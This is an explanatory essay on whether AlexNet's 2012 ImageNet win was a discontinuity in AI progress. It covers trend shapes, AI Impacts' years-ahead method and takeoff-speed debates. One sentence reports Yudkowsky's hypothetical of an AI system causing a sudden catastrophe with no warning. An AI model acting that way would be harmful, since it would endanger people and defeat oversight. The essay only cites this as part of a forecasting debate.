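# Was 2012 a discontinuity in AI progress? Deep learning and the tests for sudden technological change

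## What happened in 2012 and how AI progress is measured

In October 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won an annual image-recognition contest with a neural network, a kind of program that learns from examples. The network, now known as AlexNet, made far fewer errors than any rival entry, and within about a year most researchers in computer vision had switched to the same method. Many people date the present era of AI from that result. Testing whether 2012 was a measurable break means identifying what had been progressing steadily before that year and checking whether it departed from its trend. Such a break is usually called a "discontinuity", which can mean either a one-off jump or a lasting change in the speed of progress. The two are easy to confuse.

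### Neural networks, training and GPUs

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many small ones, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the sum. AlexNet's rule was max(0, x), which keeps the sum if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. With inputs of 2, 1 and 3 and weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.2, the sum is 1 − 1 + 0.6, so the neuron outputs 0.6. In image recognition, the first inputs are the colour values of the pixels, and the last neurons give a probability for each possible label.

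The weights decide what the network does, and training is the process of finding good ones. The programmer starts with random weights and runs labelled examples through the network. As Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains, each round of training strengthens the connections that push towards the right answer and weakens those that push towards a wrong one. The method for working out which are which is backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986. It starts from the error at the output and goes backwards through the network, computing a gradient for every weight: how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. In its simplest form the adjustment is then

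new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

One such step changes very little, so AlexNet's training adjusted the weights after every batch of 128 images and went through more than a million images many times.

"Deep" refers to the number of layers. The networks of the late 1950s had a single layer of adjustable weights, which was not enough for complicated tasks. In a deep network, each layer works on the output of the one before, so early layers can respond to edges and patches of colour and later ones to combinations of these. By the 1990s banks were using such networks to read cheques, but the method did badly on larger and more complex pictures, and most researchers moved on. In the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton attributed the long delay to deep networks' need for "far more labeled data and hugely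 more computation".

The computing power came from hardware built for video games. Training a neural network takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, but most of them do not depend on one another, since the sum for each neuron in a layer can be computed separately. An ordinary central processor does calculations largely in sequence, while a graphics processor, or GPU, has hundreds of simpler units that work side by side, designed to draw different parts of a screen at once. In 2006 Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use those units for other purposes. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history from the Computer History Museum, points out that GPUs suited neural networks because training consists largely of repeated matrix multiplications, which GPUs do in parallel.

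### The ImageNet contest and AlexNet

The labelled data came from ImageNet, a collection of images that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students built in the late 2000s. Li wanted pictures of every common kind of object, and took some 22,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words. She and her student Jia Deng estimated that students would need more than 18 years to label the images. According to Understanding AI, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk finished in two, labelling about 14 million images. Few people noticed ImageNet when it came out in 2009, so Li turned part of it into a contest.

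The ImageNet contest ran every year from 2010. Its main task was to name what a photograph shows, choosing among 1,000 categories. PASCAL VOC, the contest it was modelled on, had 20 categories and roughly 20,000 images, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, the closing workshop slides by Deng, Berg and colleagues (2012), lists 1,281,167 labelled training images for that year's round. The organisers then tested the programs on new photographs whose labels they had withheld. A program could give five labels per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which none of the five was correct. Allowing five guesses is sensible because a photograph can show several things, such as a dog and a sofa, but has only one official label.

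Programs had to tell apart 130 kinds of canine, among other categories. Some categories were much harder than others. Averaged over all the 2012 submissions, the top-5 error was below 1% for geysers and 88% for ladles. The list of categories also changed somewhat between rounds, and Russakovsky and colleagues count 639 that appeared in every contest from 2010 to 2014.

The winners of the first two rounds fed hand-designed features, such as descriptions of local edges, to a support vector machine, a simpler learning method that was popular at the time. The lowest error rate fell only slightly, from about 28% to 26%, and Li began to wonder whether the project had been a mistake.

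The Toronto entry of 2012, AlexNet, was submitted under the name SuperVision. Two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built it with Hinton as their adviser. It was a convolutional network, meaning that its early layers apply the same small filter at every position in the image and so need far fewer weights. Yann LeCun, a former postdoctoral researcher of Hinton's, had developed networks of this type for handwriting two decades before, and a Swiss group had won smaller image contests with a GPU-trained one in 2011. AlexNet differed from LeCun's designs mainly in size. It had eight layers and 60 million adjustable parameters, compared with seven layers and 60,000 parameters in a network LeCun described in 1998.

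A network that large can memorise its training images. To prevent this, the team trained it on random crops and mirror images of each picture. They also used a new technique, dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in certain layers at each step. Training took five to six days on two gaming GPUs, in a computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. Each GPU had 3 gigabytes of memory, so he split the network between them. According to Hsu, Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network.

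The official ImageNet results list a top-5 error of 15.3% for the team's best entry and 26.2% for the runner-up, a group from the University of Tokyo. People usually quote these numbers, which slightly overstate AlexNet's lead because the 15.3% entry used extra training images. With only the supplied images, the team reached 16.4%. A later analysis by ImageNet showed AlexNet ahead of the runner-up in nearly all categories.

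Krizhevsky presented the work to a packed room in Florence that October. According to the journalist Cade Metz, LeCun then called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Many of the veterans present were unconvinced and wanted to know whether the success would extend from labelling whole images to finding objects within them, and whether other groups could repeat it. The next contest largely answered the second question. Russakovsky and colleagues report that 24 teams took part in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and that the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. By then Google had paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and the two students had set up.

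The best-known remark from those weeks was about deep learning in general, not just AlexNet. On 23 November 2012 The New York Times ran Markoff (2012), *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, in which LeCun said that the kind of jump then visible in the accuracy of these systems was "very rare indeed". The article covered speech recognition, drug discovery and traffic signs as well as photographs, and did not mention the ImageNet contest. People who quote LeCun's words beside the ImageNet figures may mistake them for a comment on AlexNet's result alone.

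Others thought the excitement was out of proportion to the achievement. In *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?*, published in The New Yorker the same month, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2012) called deep learning only one part of the larger problem of building intelligent machines, since it lacked ways to represent causes and had no obvious means of logical inference. Ten years later the linguist Emily Bender, a regular critic of the field, told VentureBeat that 2012 did seem to have brought "some qualitative breakthroughs" in classifying images by a benchmark's labels, but that any grander claim was hype. Bender and LeCun could both be right about ImageNet and still disagree about AI, which is one reason to specify what is being measured before asking whether it jumped.

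### Performance, computing power and hardware

A metric is any quantity people track over time to measure progress. Three kinds matter here. Performance metrics, such as top-5 error, measure how well programs do a task. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train one model. A rough estimate multiplies the number of chips by their full speed, the time they ran and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Hardware metrics measure what the available chips can do, whoever uses them. A common one is price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum buys.

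The computing power researchers use can differ widely from what exists. In the same year that Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two gaming cards, researchers at Google ran a neural network on 16,000 processors. Still, the three kinds of metric are connected. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results would improve if they simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets, and Hinton told Markoff that the approach "scales beautifully". If so, a change in performance might come from a change in the computing power used, which might in turn come from a change in the chips.

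The most famous of the three trends is Moore's law, which describes hardware. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the period to two years. The law describes the chip industry's record, and no law of physics guarantees it. People also use the name loosely for the falling price of computing.

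A quantity that keeps doubling in the same length of time grows exponentially, and that length of time is its doubling time. If the quantity starts at x₀ and has a doubling time of d years, then after t years it stands at

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

On an ordinary chart such growth looks like a long flat stretch followed by a cliff, even though nothing about the process has changed. A logarithmic scale removes the illusion by giving equal distances to equal ratios, so that the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

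log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/d

which is a straight line with a slope of 1/d. A shorter doubling time makes a steeper line. Researchers often count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, each of which is about 3.3 doublings; a quantity that doubles every two years takes about 6.6 years to grow tenfold.

Suppose a measure of computing power starts at 1 and doubles every two years. The first column of figures below continues that pattern and is the baseline trend, which an observer would have extrapolated from the early years. In the next column, the measure jumps to four times the baseline in year 6 and then continues to double every two years. In the last column, it doubles every year from year 6, without a jump.

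| Year | Baseline trend | Jump in year 6 | Faster growth from year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 64 | 32 |
| 10 | 32 | 128 | 128 |
| 12 | 64 | 256 | 512 |
| 14 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |

In year 10 both altered series stand at 128, so an observer who saw only that year's figure could not tell which event had happened. On a logarithmic chart of the whole series, a jump appears as a step, after which the line runs parallel to the baseline, while a change in growth rate appears as a bend, after which the gap to the baseline keeps widening.

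Error rates are more awkward to plot than computing power. They cannot fall below zero, and a drop from 26% to 16% is a very different achievement from a drop from 10% to zero, even though both are 10 percentage points.

### Four claims about 2012

The statement that AI changed course in 2012 can mean any of the following:

1. Performance jumped: results around 2012 were suddenly much better than the baseline trend would have led anyone to expect.
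2. Performance began to improve faster, and went on doing so.
3. Training compute began to grow faster.
4. Hardware began to improve faster.

Each could be true without the others. A better algorithm can produce a jump in performance on the same chips, after which progress returns to its old pace. Training compute can grow faster while hardware improves at the same rate as before, if researchers buy more chips or run them for longer. And faster growth in compute does not necessarily make performance improve faster, if each further improvement requires more computation than the last.

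Forecasters care about the answer for two reasons. First, anyone who predicts AI progress by extending a trend assumes that the trend will hold, and a field that has broken its trend once may do so again, perhaps with little warning. Second, a trend fitted across a break gives wrong answers even if no further break ever comes. The table's two series show this if a straight line is drawn for each on the logarithmic chart from year 0 to year 14. For the series that jumped, the line predicts about 7,400 in year 20. That is well above the true figure of 4,096 because the line's slope includes the one-off gain as if it were part of the normal pace. For the series whose growth sped up, the line predicts about 54,000, less than half the true figure of 131,072.

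## What counts as a discontinuity

The two altered series in that table are easy to tell apart because the baseline is defined to double every two years. With real data, analysts have to choose the baseline. Much of the argument over whether a technology advanced suddenly is about that choice and about which quantity to chart.

### Four shapes a trend can take

A jump raises the level once and leaves the pace alone. For a baseline that starts at x₀ and doubles every d years, a jump at time T multiplies everything afterwards by a constant J:

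x(t) = J · x₀ · 2^(t/d) for t ≥ T

In the table, T was 6 and J was 4. A factor of four is two doublings, so the jump put the series four years ahead of trend. If the baseline is a straight line, a jump adds a constant to the series instead of multiplying the series by a constant.

A change of growth rate leaves the level at T where it was and replaces d with a new doubling time, d′:

x(t) = x(T) · 2^((t − T)/d′) for t ≥ T

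One event can bring both a jump ahead of trend and faster progress afterwards. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, surveys past technologies for clues about AI. One of its examples is the Fairey Delta 2, a jet that broke the air speed record in 1956. The new record was 19 years ahead of trend, and the average yearly gain then rose from 16 mph to 129 mph.

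Smooth acceleration is harder to classify. In exponential growth the percentage rate stays the same for ever. In hyperbolic growth it rises in proportion to the level already reached, so that for some constant k

(dx/dt) / x = k · x

which gives

x(t) = 1 / (k · (t* − t))

Here t* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. No real quantity can reach infinity, so growth must slow before t*, but until it does, the curve has no break. On a logarithmic chart the curve keeps bending upwards, and an observer who expects a straight line will eventually report a break.

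The last shape involves two technologies. Many methods improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. The usual formula for such an S-curve is the logistic function,

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, r the steepness and m the date of the midpoint. If a newer method has a higher ceiling, the best performance available at any time is the larger of the two:

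x(t) = max(S₁(t), S₂(t))

The record's slope changes abruptly where the curves cross, but the record itself does not jump. Suppose the old method has a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint in year 10, the new one has a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint in year 20, and r is 0.5 for both. From year 14 to year 17 the record runs 88, 92, 119, 182, so its yearly growth rises from 5% to 29% and then to 53%. Over the same years the new method's own growth slows a little, from 60% to 53%, but its earlier progress did not affect the record because it was still below it. If nobody enters the new method in the competition until it is well above the old one, the record jumps as well. This could have happened in 2012, since convolutional networks had existed for two decades before one entered the ImageNet contest.

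### One series, two readings

The middle column below is an invented series. The right-hand column is an attempt to describe it with two exponential growth rates, the second starting in year 30.

| Year | Series | Two growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 12 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 15 | 15.9 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 30 | 34.6 |
| 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 55 (forecast) | 120 | 79 |

The series comes from a single hyperbolic formula, 600/(60 − t), which does not change in year 30. Yet a two-rate curve that doubles every 30 years until then, and about every 12.6 years afterward, stays within about 15% of the series through year 50. Someone with rough historical data could defend either description, but the two lead to very different forecasts. By year 59, the hyperbola reaches 600 and the two-rate curve reaches 98.

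We can find a jump here too. The rise from 30 to 60 in the decade after year 40 is about 15 years ahead of an exponential trend based on the average pace from year 0 to year 40, and 50 years ahead of a linear one, but it matches the hyperbola exactly. Several jumps in AI Impacts' data on the size of Royal Navy ships disappear in the same way.

In hindsight it is too easy to explain breaks away like this, because a flexible enough curve will fit almost any data. A fairer test is to fit each curve to the early points only. Fitted to the first four values, a hyperbola predicts 30 and 60 for the last two decades, while a single exponential predicts about 25 and 32. But the two curves differ by only 5 or 6% over those first four values, so modest errors in the early data would be enough to make it impossible to tell which curve was right.

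In economic history too, people who agree about every figure can still disagree about whether there was a break. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published an analysis in which the world economy has, on average, grown faster as it got larger. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* compares this hyperbolic pattern with a rival account, in which the growth rate made a kind of step change in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and examines how well anyone can estimate growth rates that far back. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the main alternative to a single accelerating curve as a series of separate "growth modes": before farming, after farming and after industrialisation.

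### Two usages of the word

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as "abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation" and measures it in years ahead of trend. A jump of ten years is moderate and one of a hundred is large. A discontinuity is robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the rules for extrapolating past trends. Researchers treat a trend as linear or exponential unless it is "very clearly something else", and they do not usually search for a better-fitting curve. When growth speeds up, they keep the old trend after one surprising point but generally start a new one after two in a row. A lasting change in the growth rate may therefore add only one or two discontinuities to the count, because the new rate then becomes the baseline. AI Impacts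 reports such a change separately, as a change in the rate of progress.

"Discontinuity" has a different meaning in the debate over AI "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that takeoff will look like a continuous acceleration rather than one small group's breakthrough, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build it first. He sees advanced AI as a further acceleration in hyperbolic growth that is already under way. On that view, even an enormous rise in the growth rate is not a discontinuity if it follows the existing curve. A discontinuity would be a switch to a new mode of growth, visible as a jump in either the level or the growth rate.

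Progress that is continuous in this sense can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is close in height to the points a millimetre away. Its example is the researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

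Christiano made the claim testable by stating it in terms of doublings. As given in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the claim is that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The hyperbola passes this test, since its doublings might take eight years, then four, then two, then one. An economy that went straight from doubling every twenty years to doubling in one would fail it. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

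A change can count as a discontinuity under either usage but not the other. A hyperbolic trend can produce jumps under AI Impacts' rules but none under Christiano's. If training compute had abruptly begun to double four times as fast in 2012, it might still never have gotten ten years ahead of trend between one data point and the next. In that case AI Impacts would record no discontinuity, but under Christiano's usage there would be a break in the growth rate unless some longer curve had been leading up to it. Neither usage is wrong, but anyone who calls 2012 a discontinuity needs to say which baseline they mean.

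Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the spacing of the data, since in practice "sudden" means that the change happened between two observations. The Industrial Revolution took generations, but it looks sudden on a chart of the last 10,000 years. The ImageNet contest produced one set of results a year, so those results can't be used to distinguish an overnight jump from ten months of steady improvement.

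### The vertical axis

Suppose an image-recognition program's error rate falls from 40% to 20% in one year and to 10% in the next. Its accuracy rises by 20 points and then by 10, so progress seems to be slowing. On a logarithmic scale, the two halvings of the error rate are equal steps, so progress looks steady. The number of images per mistake goes from 2.5 to 5 to 10, so progress looks like it is accelerating. Relative to the first year's pace, the final result is half a year behind trend in accuracy, on trend on the logarithmic scale, and a full year ahead in images per mistake.

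Calling one of these scales linear requires a better reason than a tidy chart. The hyperbolic series in the table becomes a straight line if one plots 1/x, but nobody would conclude that it grew at a constant speed. If a company pays the same amount to correct every mistake, its costs are proportional to the raw error rate, so the raw error rate is the right thing to plot. A logarithmic axis is natural for spending on chips, because a firm that reinvests a constant share of its income grows by a constant percentage. No such argument is readily available for "how good AI is at seeing".

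Lewis (2026) turned this difficulty into a general argument against charts of AI progress in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. The argument starts by distinguishing three types of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Calling one model a big leap, or saying that progress is speeding up, requires an interval scale because both claims compare differences. Saying that capability grows exponentially requires a ratio scale.

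The next premise is that people seldom care about a test score for its own sake. They care about some ability behind it, which they have to infer in two steps, first from the score to the skill the test is meant to measure, and then from that skill to the ability they care about. For example, a maths test may be a poor measure of skill at answering maths questions, and that skill is only part of being good at maths.

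These links preserve order fairly well, but they preserve distances only when they are almost as tight as physical laws. If two people take the same maths test, the one with the higher score is probably better at maths, even when both links are loose. But although six out of ten is 50% more than four out of ten, it would be absurd to call the person who scored six 50% better at maths. Running 100 metres in half the time does more or less mean being twice as fast, because the measurement and the ability are nearly the same thing.

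The remaining premise is that no current measure of AI has links that tight, and Lewis examines these measures in turn. Benchmark scores have floors and ceilings, and a point near the top may be worth far more or far less than one in the middle. Elo ratings, used in chess, do convert into a true ratio scale, but that scale measures only the odds of winning, and most work is not a contest against an opponent.

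The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines about 50 benchmarks into one number per model, using the formula

score = σ(α · (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ a standard S-shaped curve. With α at 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. Those distances come from the choice of σ. Lewis grants that replacing σ with another reasonable curve would leave the broad picture much the same. The more serious assumption, in his view, is that σ has the same shape for every benchmark. Drop that and only the order of the models remains.

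METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Although minutes are real units with a true zero, treating capability as proportional to them would make that single upgrade a bigger advance than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.3 doublings. Lewis suspects that the exponential growth in time horizons comes partly from the way people work, since the time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder.

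Lewis concludes that the existing measures can rank models but cannot show how fast AI is improving. He applies this to an acceleration that appears around 2024 in both the Epoch index and METR's horizons. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, arrived at about that time, and so did many new benchmarks that reward this approach. The two measures may therefore share a distortion instead of confirming each other, though Lewis calls his evidence for a shared distortion far from conclusive.

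In the LessWrong discussion of *General capability*, one commenter wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with it. Another recommended taking the logarithm of METR's horizons, which produces straight lines. Lewis answered that a straight line on a chart doesn't show that the scale is proportional to capability. This seems right, since the hyperbola is also straight when plotted as 1/x. A third commenter noted that the Epoch index and the time horizon correlate at 0.85, much as people's scores on different intelligence tests do. Lewis accepted this as evidence for a general sense of "more capable", but said that it helps to rank systems and hardly helps to measure how far apart they are.

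Other replies to Lewis are stronger. One is that capability has many dimensions, and that if every proxy is improving quickly, the exact shape of the curve often makes no difference to what anyone should do. Another is that temperature, Lewis's model of a good scale, was itself argued over for a long time, and that engineers manage without a perfect axis by picking a concrete outcome, finding measurements that predict it and continuing to check them. Lewis's own advice is similar, which is to ask specific questions and use economic indicators for the broad picture. A reader also asked for a sensitivity test, such as recomputing the index with different curves to see whether the 2024 acceleration persists. Lewis guessed that it would, but did not think this would prove the acceleration real. The objection is therefore less useful to someone who has to decide whether a particular trend has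 changed, because no favourable result could answer it.

Lewis and Vaintrob also disagree about which metrics to trust. Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier post that Lewis draws on, makes the same criticism of benchmarks that combine miscellaneous tasks, but objects less to "natural" metrics such as METR's time horizon or an agent's profits. Both can be right, because a claim that the time horizon has doubled is sound if it is taken only as a claim about the time horizon, and not as a claim that AI is twice as capable.

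What, then, is safe to say? Let g be any function that keeps scores in the same order, and replace every score y with g(y). It remains true that AlexNet beat every other entry in 2012, that it set a record, and that no earlier entry had passed the mark it reached. The time that rivals took to match it stays the same too, since g does nothing to the calendar. The size of the jump is another matter. If three successive yearly results are y₁, y₂ and y₃, then on the scale g the last is

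(g(y₃) − g(y₂)) / (g(y₂) − g(y₁)) − 1

years ahead of a straight-line trend. As long as each result improves on the last, a suitable g will produce any figure above −1. Whether progress sped up or slowed down, and whether it was exponential or hyperbolic, depends on g in the same way.

That result is less of a problem in practice, because few of the possible scales are sensible. Lewis notes that people can often rank the differences between levels as well as the levels themselves. Most would agree, for example, that the gap in how democratic countries are is larger between the United States and North Korea than between the United States and Iceland. A practical compromise is to look for a jump on each of the few scales that somebody might sensibly defend. If it appears on all of them, the choice of scale probably doesn't explain it.

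### Inputs, outputs and whole fields

Counts of dollars, chips and arithmetic operations avoid most of this problem because they have a true zero, and a doubling means the same thing however the data are plotted. So if the doubling time of training compute changed around 2012, that change does not depend on the choice of scale. Vaintrob suggests watching inputs such as investment partly for this reason.

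The drawback of measuring inputs to AI development is that most people want to know about the outputs, meaning what the resulting systems can do or what difference they make. Suppose a score rises by three points every time training compute doubles. If compute doubles every two years, the score gains 1.5 points a year, and if the doubling time shortens to six months, it gains six points a year. A one-off quadrupling of compute would add six points once. In this simple case, each kind of break in the input produces the same kind of break in the output. In practice, better algorithms and diminishing returns weaken that link.

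"Effective compute" falls between the two. It counts the operations that an earlier reference method would have needed to reach the same performance, so if a model needs only a tenth as many, its effective compute is ten times its actual compute. This measures the efficiency of algorithms on a ratio scale, but as Lewis points out, ten times the effective compute does not make a model ten times as capable.

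Outputs can be narrow or broad, and broad ones may respond late to a change in the technology. Christiano's doubling test uses world output, which is about as broad as an output can be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his opponent in that debate, who has long argued that takeoff would be sudden, objected that the economy might keep growing at 5% a year until an AI system caused a catastrophe within seconds, with no boom beforehand. Smooth economic growth is therefore weak evidence that the underlying technology advanced smoothly.

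A single technology can be measured in many ways, and it may jump on one metric but not another. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight, but there is no clear sign that they made explosions cheaper. The group lists eight possible metrics for the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibres from seeds, including the cost of ginned cotton and injuries to workers. With enough metrics to choose from, someone can always find one that jumped. AI Impacts therefore rules out contrived metrics, such as one researcher's weekly seltzer deliveries from a particular grocery shop.

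A break in a whole field is a stronger claim than a break in one metric. It implies that many measures departed from their trends at around the same time, and that they were independent enough for their agreement to count as evidence. Vaintrob roughly estimates that twenty benchmarks with the same trend may amount to something like three independent pieces of evidence, because their designers respond to the same models and have similar ideas about what to test.

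## Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress, with ImageNet as the example

AI Impacts uses a simple calculation to work out how many years a result is ahead of trend. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how fast the metric had been improving beforehand. For ImageNet, the result can depend heavily on that estimate because there were only two contests before AlexNet.

### The procedure

The first step is to find a metric. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, from Facebook and Quora posts, a bounty on its website and image searches for steep graphs. For each one, the researchers looked for a quantity that people plausibly care about and that someone had recorded over time. Their choice often depended on what data were available. If a reader had told them that fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997, they might have looked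 up the hooks' strength, their cost, or how many fish one hook could catch. They had no formal procedure for picking cases, and they warn that the collection is heavily biased towards large discontinuities because they went looking for them.

The next step is to fix the earlier rate. A researcher decides whether the metric had been growing linearly or exponentially and in which year the relevant trend began. The rate is then the average between the first and last points of that stretch, with no line of best fit. Let g(y) be the metric itself for a linear trend and its logarithm for an exponential one. If the baseline runs from point a to point b, the rate is

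r = (g(y_b) − g(y_a)) / (t_b − t_a)

and a new result c is ahead of trend by

years ahead = (g(y_c) − g(y_b)) / r − (t_c − t_b)

AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that has been growing by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the development is 95 years ahead of trend, far above the ten-year threshold and just under the hundred-year threshold for a large discontinuity.

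Because the measure subtracts the elapsed time, progress that only catches up with the earlier trend does not count. If a metric does not improve for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress in a day, the jump scores zero, however sudden it felt.

Finally, a researcher judges whether the jump is robust. If the data never fitted any line well, a point far from the best-guess line is not very surprising.

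Every step except the arithmetic involves judgment. Researchers exclude a point from consideration if it has fewer than two predecessors, if earlier records are probably missing, or if its value is too uncertain. When sources give a range, researchers use the highest figure they are confident of. They tend to fit an exponential when the shape of the trend is ambiguous, and a straight line when the curve does not bend upwards. The choice of start date matters a great deal. AI Impacts describes a trend that is flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards. A researcher judging a new result in 1992 might measure the rate of progress from 1967. Measuring from 1900 would give a much lower rate, and therefore a bigger jump for the same result.

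### The ImageNet calculation

Russakovsky and colleagues list the best top-5 error of every team in the early contests. A group led by NEC Labs America won in 2010 with 28.2%, Xerox Research Centre Europe won in 2011 with 25.8%, and AlexNet won in 2012 with 16.4%. All three used only the training images the organisers supplied.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report the better-known error rate of 15.3% in the abstract of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It comes from the entry that used extra training images, which averaged the predictions of seven networks: the five behind the 16.4% result and two that the team had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection. A single network, without averaging or extra images, had an error rate of 18.2%. The 16.4% figure is the fairest of the three to compare with earlier winners, because the 2010 winner also averaged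 several models.

The raw error rate had been falling by 28.2 − 25.8 = 2.4 points a year. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points, which is 3.9 years of progress at that rate. One year had passed, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of trend.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, published in February 2020, repeats the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate and with the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the number of images per mistake. The researchers doubted that the error rate itself falls in a straight line, since going from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than going from 2% to 1%. They thought a straight line more plausible on the other two scales.

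| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain to 2011 | Gain to 2012 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Natural log of error (%) | 3.34 | 3.25 | 2.80 | 0.089 | 0.453 | 4.1 |
| Images per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

These figures round to the 3, 4 and 6 years that AI Impacts reports, and the base of the logarithm does not affect them. The S-shaped scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index would give 3.7 years. AlexNet was well ahead of trend on every scale anyone is likely to defend, but it was never ten years ahead, so it does not count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts did add the six-year figure to a list of notable discontinuities of under ten years.

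### How much rests on two contests

The researchers concede that with only two earlier contests to go on, "the shape of the curve prior to AlexNet is entirely ambiguous". The slope is nearly as uncertain.

The random choice of test photographs adds little uncertainty. With 100,000 test images, Russakovsky and colleagues put AlexNet's error between 16.0% and 16.8% with 99.9% confidence, and the runner-up's between 25.7% and 26.7%. But those intervals don't account for which teams happened to enter. Eleven teams took part in 2010, four in 2011 and six in 2012, so the absence of a single team could have greatly changed the baseline.

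If the NEC group had not entered in 2010, Xerox would have won with 33.6%, the drop to 2011 would have been 7.8 points, and AlexNet would have been about ten weeks ahead of trend on the raw scale. If Xerox had instead skipped 2011, the best entry that year would have been the University of Amsterdam's, at 31.0%, which is worse than the winning result of 2010. The record would not have improved that year, so the earlier rate would have been zero, and any improvement in 2012 would have counted as infinitely many years ahead.

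Smaller changes also matter, particularly to the last point before the event, because the calculation uses it twice. A worse result in 2011 lowers the earlier rate of progress and increases AlexNet's gain. The table below shows the effect of adding one percentage point to the 2011 result, along with some other variations.

| Figures used | Errors (%) | Raw | Log | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
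| Contest winners | 28.2, 25.8, 16.4 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| AlexNet with extra images | 28.2, 25.8, 15.3 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Same test images throughout | 28.2, 25.7, 17.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| NEC absent in 2010 | 33.6, 25.8, 16.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 2011 winner one point worse | 28.2, 26.8, 16.4 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

Only the last row contains a jump of more than ten years. So AlexNet could have officially counted as a discontinuity if one research group had done slightly worse in 2011, even though the program itself would have been the same.

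The row with the same test images is there because the contest also changed somewhat from year to year. In 2011, when the organisers added a task that required programs to locate objects, they changed 321 of the 1,000 categories and dropped ones such as "New Zealand beach", which has no obvious outline. In 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the results comparable because the number of categories and images stayed about the same.

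The 2012 images seem to have been slightly harder than those of earlier years. The Xerox group, joined in 2012 by partners from the French institute INRIA, reported that its new training method was about 2% better than the previous year's, yet its error rose from 25.8% to 27.1%. A single network of AlexNet's design had an error rate of 17.0% on the 2010 test images and 18.2% on the 2012 images. If the test did get harder in 2012, the contest results understate AlexNet's improvement over earlier entries.

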